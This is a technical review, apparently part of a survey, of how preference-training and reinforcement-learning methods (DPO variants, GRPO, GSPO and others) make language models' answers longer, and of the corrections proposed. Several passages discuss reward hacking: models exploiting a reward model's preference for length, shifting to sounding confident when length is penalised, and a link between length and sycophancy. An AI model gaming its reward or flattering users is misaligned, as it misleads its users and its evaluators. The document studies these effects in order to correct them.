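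The researchers also tried adding pairs in which an answer to the right prompt, even one that judges had rejected, is preferred to an answer to a different prompt. This lowered the reward model's correlation with length on all three datasets without reducing its accuracy. On WebGPT, it cut PPO's answers from 230 tokens to 139, and the shorter answers had a 49% win rate against those from ordinary PPO. On RLCD, however, answers grew to 112 tokens and did worse.

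Singhal and colleagues tracked the margin between the two answers in each pair during training to see how reward models come to rely on length. Most margins stayed near zero, so the model learned little from most pairs. In the pairs it ranked confidently, the chosen answer tended to be longer. When it was confidently wrong, the rejected answer was almost always longer. The model may therefore learn to favor longer answers from a small number of easy pairs, then apply that rule to all the others.

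### Paraphrases and sampled answers

PPO learns from sampled answers and the scores a separate reward model gives them. It doesn't compare the log-probabilities of a long string and a short one, so a long answer with a million possible wordings starts at no disadvantage.

The number of wordings also cancels in PPO's average update, much as it does in SFT. If half of all sampled answers are long, long answers supply half of the samples used in the updates, whether they can be worded in ten ways or a million. The argument about contrastive losses therefore doesn't apply to PPO, yet WebGPT answers still more than doubled in length, so severe verbosity can arise without a paraphrase effect.

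A weaker effect from the discussion of DPO could still apply, because a long answer has more points whose wording can be improved. But better wording should also raise the reward of answers of the same length, and on WebGPT almost none of the gain came from higher reward at the same length.

### DPO's overshoot

DPO can turn an even smaller length difference between chosen and rejected answers into a large increase in length. Park and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a dataset of human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. In HH-RLHF, chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In TL;DR, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and they got longer as $\beta$ fell, as expected from reward hacking.

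The rule from the start of this section gives increases of roughly similar size. At $\beta = 0.1$, the 3.9-token difference in HH-RLHF should add 39 tokens, or about 50%, and the 2.7-token difference in TL;DR should add 27, or about 74%. HH-RLHF's lengths are far from normally distributed, since chosen answers have a mean of 79.6 tokens but a median of 57. If lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 78 tokens, the same preference doubles the average to about 156. At $\beta = 0.05$, the ideal average has no finite value, and answers would grow until they reached the program's length limit.

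These calculations are for ideal solutions, which real training on fixed pairs may not approach. They also predict only 8 extra tokens for HH-RLHF at $\beta = 0.5$, so a much larger increase at that setting would need another cause. But they show that a 3.9-token difference could explain a doubling, and they don't involve the number of paraphrases.

Length also increases early in training. On HH-RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$, answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of an epoch. The win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. Park and colleagues suggest that DPO quickly learned to exploit the judge's preference for length but failed to learn subtler features of quality.

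### The implicit reward on a model's own answers

To find the cause of the overshoot, they examined DPO's implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times an answer's log-ratio. The reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the preference data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the trained models' own answers. They conclude that DPO exploits length outside the range of its training data, much as reinforcement learning exploits a separate reward model.

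Paraphrase multiplicity could contribute to this contrast. If training on one long chosen answer also makes its other wordings more probable, long answers that are not in the data would gain reward too. But DPO subtracts the starting gap between long and short strings, and the toy model that adjusts each choice raised the share of long answers only from 50% to 54%. Ordinary extrapolation could explain the contrast without paraphrase multiplicity, because a reward that rises slightly with length among short answers can have a large effect when the model starts writing much longer ones.

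The statistic is weak evidence for either explanation, because some correlation with length arises automatically. When the trained model samples a token, the average log-ratio at that step is a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. These averages add up over an answer. If they are 0.02 nats per token, the total log-ratio averages about 2 nats for a 100-token answer and about 6 for a 300-token answer, even if training taught the model nothing about length.

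This can produce correlations as large as those Park and colleagues found. Let $k$ be the average KL divergence per token, and let $\mu$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of answer length. If the differences between the models are small and tokens contribute independently, the share of the reward's variance that length explains is roughly

$$\frac{k s^2}{k s^2 + 2\mu}$$

If answer length has a mean of 150 tokens and a standard deviation of 100, and $k = 0.02$, the share is 40%. Answers in the preference data don't come from the trained model, so their log-ratios don't necessarily add up in this way. That could explain the contrast without any exploitation of length, but it wouldn't explain the doubling in answer length.

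Freedom of wording affects this sum, because a token with only one plausible option is about equally probable under both models and so adds almost nothing. In the toy model, the trained model uses one particular wording of each later point 60% of the time instead of 25%, and each such point adds an average of 0.27 nats. But this addition comes from a stronger preference for particular phrases, which doesn't by itself make longer answers more likely.

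A better test would use the implicit reward to score answers of different lengths written by a third model. If the reward still rose with length, DPO would have learned a general preference for long answers. Repeating the test on text with only one correct form could show whether paraphrases contribute to that preference.

### Length bias in newer reward models

Developers have since tried to remove length bias from the data used to train reward models. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics problems. One was released in 2023 and built on the language model DeBERTa, and the other four were newer. For each problem, a language model wrote an incorrect solution, averaging 184 words, and a correct one, averaging 171. It then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words.

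A reward model that rewards correctness should score the correct solution higher than the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct one contains padding. The table shows how often each model scored the correct solution higher. The last column gives results after a correction.

| Reward model | Correct solution | Padded correct solution | Padded, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
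| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for long text. The newer models gave padded solutions lower scores. This is reasonable, since padding wastes the reader's time, but AllenAI's model preferred a wrong solution to a padded correct one 44% of the time. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection in the training data. The padded solutions may also have been worse in other ways, because an 8-billion-parameter model wrote them and its instructions only required it to leave the final answer unchanged.

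Although the newer models penalize length in some cases, their rewards rose with length on RewardBench2, a broader set of prompts and answers. The rank correlations were 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. Much of this correlation probably reflects differences between prompts, since some prompts have longer answers that also score higher. Among 64 answers to the same general question, the correlations were much weaker, from −0.06 to 0.13 for the newer models and 0.17 for DeBERTa. These same-prompt correlations are the relevant ones for training, where a language model's answers are compared only with other answers to the same prompt.

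### Two ways to correct the score

The correction in the table works inside the reward model. Before it outputs a score, a reward model summarizes the prompt and answer in an internal vector $h$. Fein and colleagues average these vectors over padded correct solutions and over concise ones, subtract the second average from the first, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ that represents padding. They then remove the part of $h$ that lies along it:

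$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If the final score is a weighted sum $w \cdot h$, the new score is the old one minus $(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$. The factor $w \cdot p$ is positive if the reward model scores padding higher and negative if it scores padding lower, so the same operation can correct either bias. The correction reduced overall accuracy on RewardBench2 only slightly, from an average of 70.1% to 69.3%.

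A direction learned from mathematics doesn't always work as intended on other tasks. For AllenAI's model, the correction reduced the excessive penalty on padded solutions but raised the correlation between reward and length on RewardBench2 from 0.37 to 0.44. To test the method on general questions, the researchers built new directions from the longest and shortest answers to similar questions.

The other correction, reward calibration (Huang et al., 2025), adjusts the score itself. It fits a smooth curve that predicts reward from length and subtracts the prediction from each score. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to the same five reward models on general questions. When answers to all prompts were pooled, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and all four newer models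 ended up tending to give shorter answers higher scores.

Subtracting a linear length trend from rewards can create a bias toward short answers when the trend comes from differences between prompts. Suppose answers to one prompt have about 50 tokens and an average reward of 1, while answers to another have about 500 tokens and an average reward of 3, and length has no effect on reward within either prompt. A straight line through the two groups still rises by 0.44 per 100 tokens. Subtracting that line gives a 600-token answer to the second prompt a reward 0.44 lower than that of an equally good 500-token answer.

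On mathematics problems, calibration had the opposite effect and made all four newer models favour longer answers. This may be because harder problems have longer solutions and lower rewards, so the curve slopes downward. When AllenAI's model picked the best of 64 solutions, calibration reduced the share of correct picks from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Removing an internal direction did better on this test, bringing the correlations within prompts closer to zero for all five models on general questions. On mathematics problems, it raised the average share of correct picks from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa. The newer models' milder length bias apparently did little harm on these problems.

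### When one correction creates another bias

Even a successful correction for length can lead the model to exploit another flaw in the reward, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each sampled answer's reward with the average for its group. The reward was Skywork-Llama-8B's score minus a penalty for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

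| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average tokens | Stated confidence | Accuracy on TriviaQA | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 192 | 81% | 56% | 60% |
| 0 | 204 | 80% | 56% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 | 82% | 52% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 | 84% | 41% | 62% |

TriviaQA requires short factual answers in the model's own words, while MMLU is multiple-choice. The larger penalty shortened answers and left MMLU scores unchanged, but the model became less accurate on TriviaQA and more confident in its answers. Checking only length and MMLU would not have revealed this.

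In the first two rows, training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 6%, far less than PPO did on WebGPT. The newer reward model's weaker bias may be the reason, but the runs were also short, and the program stopped every answer at 256 tokens during training.

The covariance formula shows how a length penalty could raise stated confidence. Expressions of doubt add words, so longer answers may sound less confident. Suppose length has a standard deviation of 50 tokens, stated confidence has one of 10 percentage points, and their correlation is −0.4. With $\beta = 0.1$, a penalty of 0.004 per token shortens answers by an average of 100 tokens and raises average stated confidence by 8 points, even though the penalty depends only on length.

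It is less certain that this mechanism explains the experiment. Compared with the run without a penalty, confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and accuracy varied widely between runs (95% interval: 29% to 52%). Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the new answers earned more reward for sounding confident, and they didn't count refusals. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do hidden damage, but weaker evidence that the model had started to exploit confidence instead of length.

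Length may be similarly linked to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged at fault in a dispute. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Favouring short answers could therefore also favour sycophantic ones, though sycophancy did not change significantly in the GRPO runs.

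They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. In their proof, the reward model, the correction and the test answers stay the same while the starting language model changes. The correction improves one model's answers and damages another's because length correlates with different features in each model's answers. None of the 30 published studies of corrections they surveyed reported enough evidence to rule out such damage. They recommend optimizing at least two language models against the corrected reward and measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers.

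## Length normalization and other corrections

DPO and the reference-free losses have no separate reward model, so researchers have changed the losses themselves to correct for length bias. Most of these changes target biased labels or the extra terms that a long answer adds to the gradient. Averaging an answer's log-probability over its tokens also removes the effect of the number of paraphrases.

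A chosen answer of 200 tokens and a rejected answer of 100 start with log-probabilities of about −170 and −85 if each token carries 0.85 nats of free choice, the value estimated earlier for a model after SFT. DPO subtracts these starting values, so the difference between the two answers starts at zero. The summed reference-free loss with $\beta = 0.1$ does not subtract them, so it gives this pair an initial weight of 0.9998, or 0.0002 if the lengths are swapped.

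### A penalty for each token

R-DPO, the method of Park and colleagues, subtracts a fixed amount $\lambda$ from the reward for every token. Repeating DPO's derivation with this reward gives

$$L_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \beta\,[\,g(y_c) - g(y_r)\,] + \lambda\,(|y_c| - |y_r|) \big)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The sign looks wrong at first, because a longer chosen answer gets a larger lead, but a larger lead means a smaller weight in training. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the 100 extra tokens in the example add 1 to the lead and lower the pair's starting weight from 0.50 to 0.27. If the shorter answer were the chosen one, the weight would rise to 0.73.

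A penalty of $\lambda$ per token corrects for label bias. If judges' preferences add $c$ per token to the hidden score, the ideal solution changes the average length by $c\sigma^2/\beta$ without the penalty and by $(c - \lambda)\sigma^2/\beta$ with it, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance in length. Setting $\lambda = c$ therefore leaves the average unchanged, although the chosen answer still contributes 200 terms to the gradient and the rejected one 100. The penalty isn't needed to correct for the number of paraphrases in DPO, because that number already cancels in the ideal solution. Under the summed reference-free loss, however, a penalty of $\beta h$ per token, where $h$ is the free choice per token, would cancel the effect of a number of wordings that grows exponentially with length. In the example, this penalty is 0.085 per token.

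Park and colleagues' penalty brought the lengths of Pythia-2.8B's answers close to those of the SFT model. With GPT-4 as judge, win rates rose slightly on dialogues and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Penalized models with a small $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those of an unpenalized model with $\beta = 0.5$, but had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogues and 15% higher on summaries. Raising $\beta$ also shortens answers, but it restricts everything else the model could learn.

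The penalty was far larger than the label bias seems to require. Chosen dialogue answers were only 3.9 tokens longer than rejected ones, and the standard deviation was about 74 tokens, which gives $c \approx 0.0007$. Park and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.01$, about 14 times as much. If lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 78 tokens, the ideal solution under this penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ would average 9 tokens. The penalized models' answers were still slightly longer than the SFT model's. Either training stopped far from the ideal solution, or something besides label bias was lengthening answers. This weakens the earlier calculation that label bias alone accounted for DPO doubling the length of answers.

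### Averaging the log-probability

SimPO, from Meng and colleagues, compares average log-probabilities and asks the chosen answer to lead by a margin $m$:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \frac{\beta}{|y_c|} \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|} \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - m \right)$$

In the example, both averages start at −0.85. With the typical settings $\beta = 2$ and $m = 1$, the pair starts with a weight of 0.73 whichever answer is longer. Each token of the 200-token answer gets half as much weight as each token of the 100-token answer, so both answers have the same total weight.

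To see what happens to the number of paraphrases, suppose an answer class has total probability $p$ and $e^{hL}$ equally likely wordings, each $L$ tokens long. The log-probability of one wording is then $\ln p - hL$, and its average per token is

$$\frac{\log \pi(y)}{L} = -h + \frac{\ln p}{L}$$

The exponential count of wordings contributed the term $-hL$. Dividing by length turns this term into the constant $-h$, so a long answer no longer starts with a lower score just because it has more wordings.

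If judges are evenly split, the summed loss is lowest when the two strings are equally probable. With the number of wordings held fixed, the long class would then be about 10³⁷ times as probable as the short one. SimPO's loss is lowest when the two strings have equal average log-probabilities per token, which gives the long class 38% of the probability.

The long class's share depends heavily on how predictable the text is. If the long answer has 0.86 nats per token and the short one 0.85, the long class gets 69%. If the long answer has 0.84 instead, the long class gets 11%. Averaging therefore removes the exponential bias but doesn't guarantee that the model will write long and short answers in the right proportions. These percentages only illustrate the sensitivity, because real training can also equalize the averages by changing how predictable each wording is.

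Solving SimPO's score for an answer's probability confirms Çağatan and Akgün's point that averaging does not follow from the maximum-entropy derivation. If $r$ is SimPO's score plus a constant $b$ for the prompt, then

$$\pi(y \mid x) = e^{|y|\,(r - b)/\beta}$$

The length in the exponent would not appear in the ideal solution with an entropy bonus unless the reward itself depended on length.

Meng and colleagues justify averaging log-probabilities partly because it resembles the way models generate text. After DPO training, the chosen answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. That matters for beam search, which often ranks candidates by this average, but chatbots usually sample one token at a time without calculating it.

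Averaging also does not remove label bias, because the model can still learn from the content of long chosen answers. SimPO raised Gemma-2-9B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 51.1% to 72.4%, and the model's answers became 17% longer. The model also rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes.

### Counting equal numbers of tokens

Three variants of DPO keep the reference model and change how much each token counts. Let $g_t$ be the log-ratio for token $t$, so that an answer's full log-ratio is $g = \sum_t g_t$. Length-normalized DPO compares average log-ratios. In the version tested by Lu and colleagues, the lead inside $\sigma$ is

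$$\beta \, \frac{|y_c| + |y_r|}{2} \left[ \frac{g(y_c)}{|y_c|} - \frac{g(y_r)}{|y_r|} \right]$$

In the example, each chosen token counts 0.75 times and each rejected token 1.5 times, so each answer counts as 150 tokens.

Lu and colleagues' own method, SamPO, uses random samples of equal size. Its lead is

$$\beta \left[ \sum_{t \in S_c} g_t(y_c) - \sum_{t \in S_r} g_t(y_r) \right], \qquad |S_c| = |S_r| = \min(|y_c|, |y_r|)$$

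Here it uses all 100 rejected tokens and a random 100 of the 200 chosen tokens. Averaged over many draws, the lead is $100\beta$ times the difference between the two average log-ratios, compared with $150\beta$ for normalized DPO. The two methods therefore differ mainly in scale and random noise.

The noise can be large because a few tokens change much more than the rest. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) found that most tokens' log-probabilities in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed by less than 2.5 nats after DPO, but the largest fall within an answer was typically about 10 nats. If the 200-token chosen answer contains one such token, SamPO includes it in half of the draws, and including it lowers the log-ratio by about 10 nats.

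Lu and colleagues prefer sampling because averaging hides this variation between tokens. For Tulu 2, SamPO had a length-controlled win rate of 17.6%, compared with 14.5% for normalized DPO and 15.0% for DPO. But SamPO's answers were longer than normalized DPO's.

LD-DPO, from Liu and colleagues, discounts the part of the longer answer that extends beyond the length of the shorter one. If both the trained and reference probabilities are discounted, the log-ratio becomes

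$$\hat g(y) = \sum_{t \le n} g_t + \kappa \sum_{t > n} g_t, \qquad n = \min(|y_c|, |y_r|)$$

Setting $\kappa = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 drops the excess. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the chosen answer in the example counts as 150 tokens and the rejected one as 100. Unlike SamPO, LD-DPO always discounts the end of the longer answer, even if its conclusion or worst mistake appears there.

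The next table shows each loss on the example after some training. Both answers have become less probable, as often happens with DPO. Relative to the starting model, the log-probability of each chosen token has fallen by 0.01 nats and that of each rejected token by 0.03. The penalty, margin and discount are the same as above, with $\beta = 2$ for SimPO and 0.1 for the others.

| Loss | Weight, longer answer chosen | Weight, shorter answer chosen | Tokens counted, longer answer | Tokens counted, shorter answer |
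|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed, no reference | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 200 | 100 |
| DPO | 0.48 | 0.38 | 200 | 100 |
| R-DPO | 0.25 | 0.62 | 200 | 100 |
| SimPO | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1 | 1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 0.43 | 0.43 | 150 | 150 |
| SamPO (average lead) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 100 | 100 |
| LD-DPO | 0.46 | 0.41 | 150 | 100 |

R-DPO gives more weight to pairs in which the shorter answer won. SimPO, normalized DPO and SamPO give the same weight whether the shorter or the longer answer won, while LD-DPO only partly removes DPO's difference in weight between the two cases. None of these last four methods directly cancels a preference for length in the labels.

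### How the corrections compare

Liu and colleagues tested these methods, apart from normalized DPO, on base and chat versions of Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. All the preference pairs came from UltraFeedback. The table shows each method's AlpacaEval results averaged over the six models.

| Method | Average change in length from the starting model | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
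| Starting model | – | 19.7% |
| DPO | +21% | 21.8% |
| SimPO | +11% | 21.7% |
| SamPO | +12% | 23.0% |
| R-DPO | −4% | 22.5% |
| LD-DPO | −7% | 25.4% |

LD-DPO had the highest win rate for all six models, with answers 8% to 39% shorter than DPO's. Its answers were also shorter than each starting model's, even though UltraFeedback's chosen answers are usually longer than its rejected ones. The comparison probably favours LD-DPO, because Liu and colleagues tried ten discounts for it but generally used one setting for each of the other methods.

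The best discount $\kappa$ was 0.3 for the Llama 2 chat model, 0.5 for Llama 3 and 0.6 for Qwen2. For Llama 3, lowering $\kappa$ from 1 to 0.5 shortened answers substantially, but lowering it further had little effect on length and reduced quality. The end of a long answer evidently contains useful information about why judges preferred or rejected it.

They also applied the discount to only one side of each pair. DPO's answers from the Llama 3 chat model averaged 393 tokens. Discounting only long chosen answers reduced this to 352, discounting only long rejected answers reduced it to 351, and doing both reduced it to 308. These results conflict with their explanation that DPO causes verbosity mainly by favouring long chosen answers, and fit better with Razin and colleagues' finding that short chosen answers tend to lose probability when the rejected answer is much longer.

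Other groups rank the methods differently. In Lu and colleagues' run, SimPO lowered Tulu 2's score on grade-school mathematics from 40.6% to 29.6%, and its length-controlled win rate was only 7.8%. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO's win rate was 31.3%, compared with 23.2% for DPO, and its answers were 11% shorter. A publicly released SimPO model based on Llama 3 scored 43.4% on AlpacaEval but averaged slightly less than the original model on five ability tests.

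SamPO performed better in Lu and colleagues' tests. They also used it to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 480,000 preference examples and had 30 annotators mark its answers as acceptable or incorrect. On logical reasoning, 83.6% were acceptable, compared with 73.3% after DPO. On reading comprehension, the figures were 87.5% and 85.3%. These human ratings are useful because they don't depend on an AI judge, but Lu and colleagues don't give the lengths of the answers.

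Results for a length penalty are also mixed. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with R-DPO, which adds a length penalty. When they started from a Llama 3 model that had only been through SFT, DPO won 38.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard and R-DPO won 28.7%. When they started from the finished chat model, R-DPO was slightly ahead, with 55.0% to DPO's 54.0%. Arena-Hard's win rate isn't corrected for length, so some of R-DPO's deficit in the first case could reflect a judge's preference for longer answers. But DPO also had the higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval in that case, at 22.9% against 20.9%.

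### Whether normalization improves quality

Huang and colleagues report the clearest case of harm from length normalization. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without it, using their version of DPO, which gives more weight to tokens that receive more attention when the model judges which answer is better.

| Measure | Without normalization | With normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard win rate | 52.1% | 44.6% |
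| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 7.19 | 6.79 |
| AlpacaEval, ordinary win rate | 58.3% | 55.7% |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled win rate | 60.8% | 62.0% |

MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, and an AI judge scores the answers. Huang and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.005 to 2 for the normalized run. Their answers averaged about 360 tokens, so dividing by length nearly offset this 400-fold increase. A difference in overall strength is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

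They suggest that normalization makes the model maximize its average reward per token instead of the total reward for an answer. Shorter answers could also explain part of the pattern, because only the length-corrected measure improved. There was little length bias to remove, since the chosen answers averaged 357 tokens and the rejected ones 366. Normalizing DPO also hurt the model that Meng and colleagues trained on balanced pairs.

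Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, report a benefit from normalization. Their method uses annotators' ratings of how strongly they prefer an answer and a learned scale that changes how sharply the loss responds on each prompt. On 800 test prompts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with this method beat an ordinary DPO model 55.8% of the time without normalization and 65.3% with it. The normalized model's answers were 4% shorter than the DPO model's, while the unnormalized model's were 2% longer.

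The full 9.5-point gain can't be attributed to normalization alone, because adding it also changed how they fitted the scale. When they held the scale constant, the win rate was 54.8% without normalization and 56.6% with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On another 400 prompts, the corresponding figures were 58.1% and 62.0%. The larger gain required both normalization and the learned scale. They trained each model with only one random seed and used a reward model as the judge, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

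Im and colleagues combine normalized DPO with a penalty intended to prevent both answers from losing probability:

$$\rho \left( \log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_c) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_r)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)} \right)^2, \qquad \bar\pi(y) = \pi(y)^{1/|y|}$$

$\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the exponent $1/|y|$, a 200-token answer would usually have a negligible probability compared with a 100-token answer, so it would barely affect the penalty. In the example, the exponent brings both probabilities close to $e^{-0.85}$, or 0.43.

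Im and colleagues' method raised the length-controlled win rate from 21.7% with DPO to 25.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 23.7% to 25.5% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The Llama model's average score on seven tests of general ability fell by 3.3 points after DPO but rose by 3.0 points with their method. They found that adding the penalty to normalization improved AlpacaEval results further, so these gains don't measure the benefit of normalization alone.

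### When dividing by length creates a bias

In reinforcement learning, dividing by length can introduce the kind of bias that it removes from a reference-free loss. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and gives each an advantage $\hat A$, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Leaving out the limits on large updates, its objective is

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{\hat A_i}{|y_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} w_{i,t}$$

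Here $G$ is the number of answers, and $w_{i,t}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the answer was sampled. These ratios start at 1 and change as the model trains on the same answers.

Suppose a group has two right answers, one 100 tokens long and the other 200, and two wrong answers of the same lengths. The right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Dividing by length gives each token a credit of 0.01 in the short right answer and 0.005 in the long one, and a penalty of 0.01 in the short wrong answer and 0.005 in the long one. GRPO therefore favours short answers when the model is right and long answers when it is wrong.

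Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, conclude that high accuracy makes GRPO's answers shorter and low accuracy makes them longer. Accuracy alone doesn't imply this, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. If nine out of ten answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.33 and the wrong one has −3. The shortening and lengthening tendencies therefore cancel at any accuracy unless something else, such as a link between length and correctness, unbalances them. Liu, Yin and colleagues themselves find that the two tendencies are usually balanced in GRPO and that the bias has little effect on training.

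A variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division by length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation, which affects how much each prompt counts. In the example, every token in a right answer then gets the same credit and every token in a wrong answer the same penalty, regardless of length. DAPO divides the total for the group by the group's number of tokens, and Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *λ-GRPO* that this weights tokens within a group in the same proportions as Dr. GRPO.

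In their abstract, Wang and colleagues attribute GRPO's bias to long answers contributing too much to updates, but their formula, which is correct, gives the tokens in long answers less weight. Removing GRPO's division by length, as DAPO does, made little difference to accuracy in their runs. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 with each method's weights, and average accuracy on eight mathematics tests differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. Their own method, which learns how strongly to weight answers by length, beat both by 1.0 to 1.9 points.

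### Stronger effects in GSPO

GSPO, a later method, replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer:

$$s_i = \left( \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)} \right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that sampled the answer. The gradient of $s_i$ contains a factor of $1/|y_i|$, so each token in a long answer still gets less weight.

GSPO also treats right and wrong answers unequally. It excludes a right answer from training once $s_i$ rises above an upper limit, and a wrong answer once $s_i$ falls below a lower limit. Liu, Yin and colleagues set these limits at 1.0025 and 0.998. The lower limit is closer to 1, so training excludes more wrong answers than right ones.

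If training ignores a third of the wrong answers in the earlier example, the average push is positive for both lengths, but twice as strong for 100-token answers as for 200-token ones. The model then learns to write shorter answers. Without the division by length, the push would be equal for both lengths.

Their correction, LUSPO, multiplies each answer's term by its length:

$$J_{\text{LUSPO}} = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} s_i \, \hat A_i \, |y_i|$$

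If we again leave out the limits on $s_i$, the factor $|y_i|$ cancels the $1/|y_i|$ in the gradient, so tokens in long and short answers have equal weight apart from differences in $s_i$.

Answers were much longer under LUSPO than under GSPO. The average rose from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens with Qwen2.5-7B-Base, and from 6,757 to 11,014 with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. Accuracy was also higher under LUSPO than under GSPO. The smaller model's average on four mathematics tests rose from 37.3% to 41.3%, and the larger model's scores on two sets of competition problems rose from 76.7% to 83.6% and from 59.2% to 76.3%.

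On one dataset, GSPO steadily shortened a vision-language model's answers, while GRPO lengthened them. LUSPO prevented the decline and scored higher than GSPO on five of six tests, averaging 45.6% against 43.6%. Adding a second dataset with harder mathematics problems also stopped GSPO's decline in length, but its average score stayed at 43.6%, so longer answers alone didn't improve accuracy. LUSPO's better results may come partly from learning more from long solutions, regardless of how long the model's own answers become.

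These experiments concern reasoning, where extra tokens often help, so they don't show that LUSPO would improve a chatbot that already writes too much. The bias is also unrelated to paraphrases, because it comes from token weights applied to sampled answers.

Chen, Ban and Hsieh (2026), in *ReSPO*, object to GSPO's normalized ratio itself. The ratio is meant to correct for changes in the model since it sampled the answer. Suppose a 100-token answer and a 200-token answer both become 7.4 times as probable, a gain of 2 nats. The exact correction is 7.4 for both, but GSPO uses 1.020 for the shorter answer and 1.010 for the longer one. GSPO's limits also allow the longer answer's total log-probability to change twice as much before training ignores that answer.

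ReSPO uses the full ratio and doesn't divide the gradient by length. For long answers, this ratio can become extremely large or small. If the log-probabilities of 10,000 tokens each change independently by about 0.05 nats in either direction, the total typically changes by 5 nats, which changes the ratio by a factor of about 150. ReSPO therefore passes the ratio through a smooth function that limits very large values. The function also keeps some weight on right answers that have become much less probable, so the model can recover them.

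In six combinations of model size and reuse of sampled answers, Chen and colleagues' method, ReSPO, finished training with higher scores than every method that used hard limits, including GSPO. ReSPO changes several parts of the objective at once, so this comparison doesn't show how much harm normalizing the ratio caused. LUSPO keeps the normalized ratio and also performed better than GSPO, which suggests that dividing by length in the gradient was an important part of the problem.

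### Effects and costs

| Correction | Cause addressed | Measured effect | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-DPO | Label bias | Answers 4% shorter than the starting model's on average, compared with 21% longer for DPO (Liu and colleagues) | Needs tuning; lower Arena-Hard win rate than DPO for one of two models (Huang and colleagues) |
| SimPO | Paraphrase count and extra terms | Length-controlled win rate up from 51.1% to 72.4% for Gemma-2-9B | Answers 17% longer in that case; large loss in mathematics for Tulu 2 (Lu and colleagues) |
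| Length-normalized DPO | Extra terms | Tulu 2's answers cut from 372 tokens to 283 | Can reduce quality when pairs are already balanced |
| SamPO | Extra terms | Tulu 2's length-controlled win rate 17.6%, compared with 15.0% for DPO | Random noise; less control over length than R-DPO or LD-DPO |
| LD-DPO | Extra terms in the longer answer | Answers 8% to 39% shorter than DPO's, with higher length-controlled win rates | Discount needs tuning; too strong a discount loses useful information |
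| Dr. GRPO | Lower weight for tokens in long sampled answers | DAPO, which has the same relative token weights, stayed within 0.6 points of GRPO's accuracy | Long answers contribute more to each update |
| LUSPO | The same bias in GSPO | Accuracy up 4 points on four mathematics tests for Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Answers 51% longer in that case |
| ReSPO | Length-dependent ratio in GSPO | Higher final training scores than GSPO in six settings | Full ratios vary widely and need a more complex limit |
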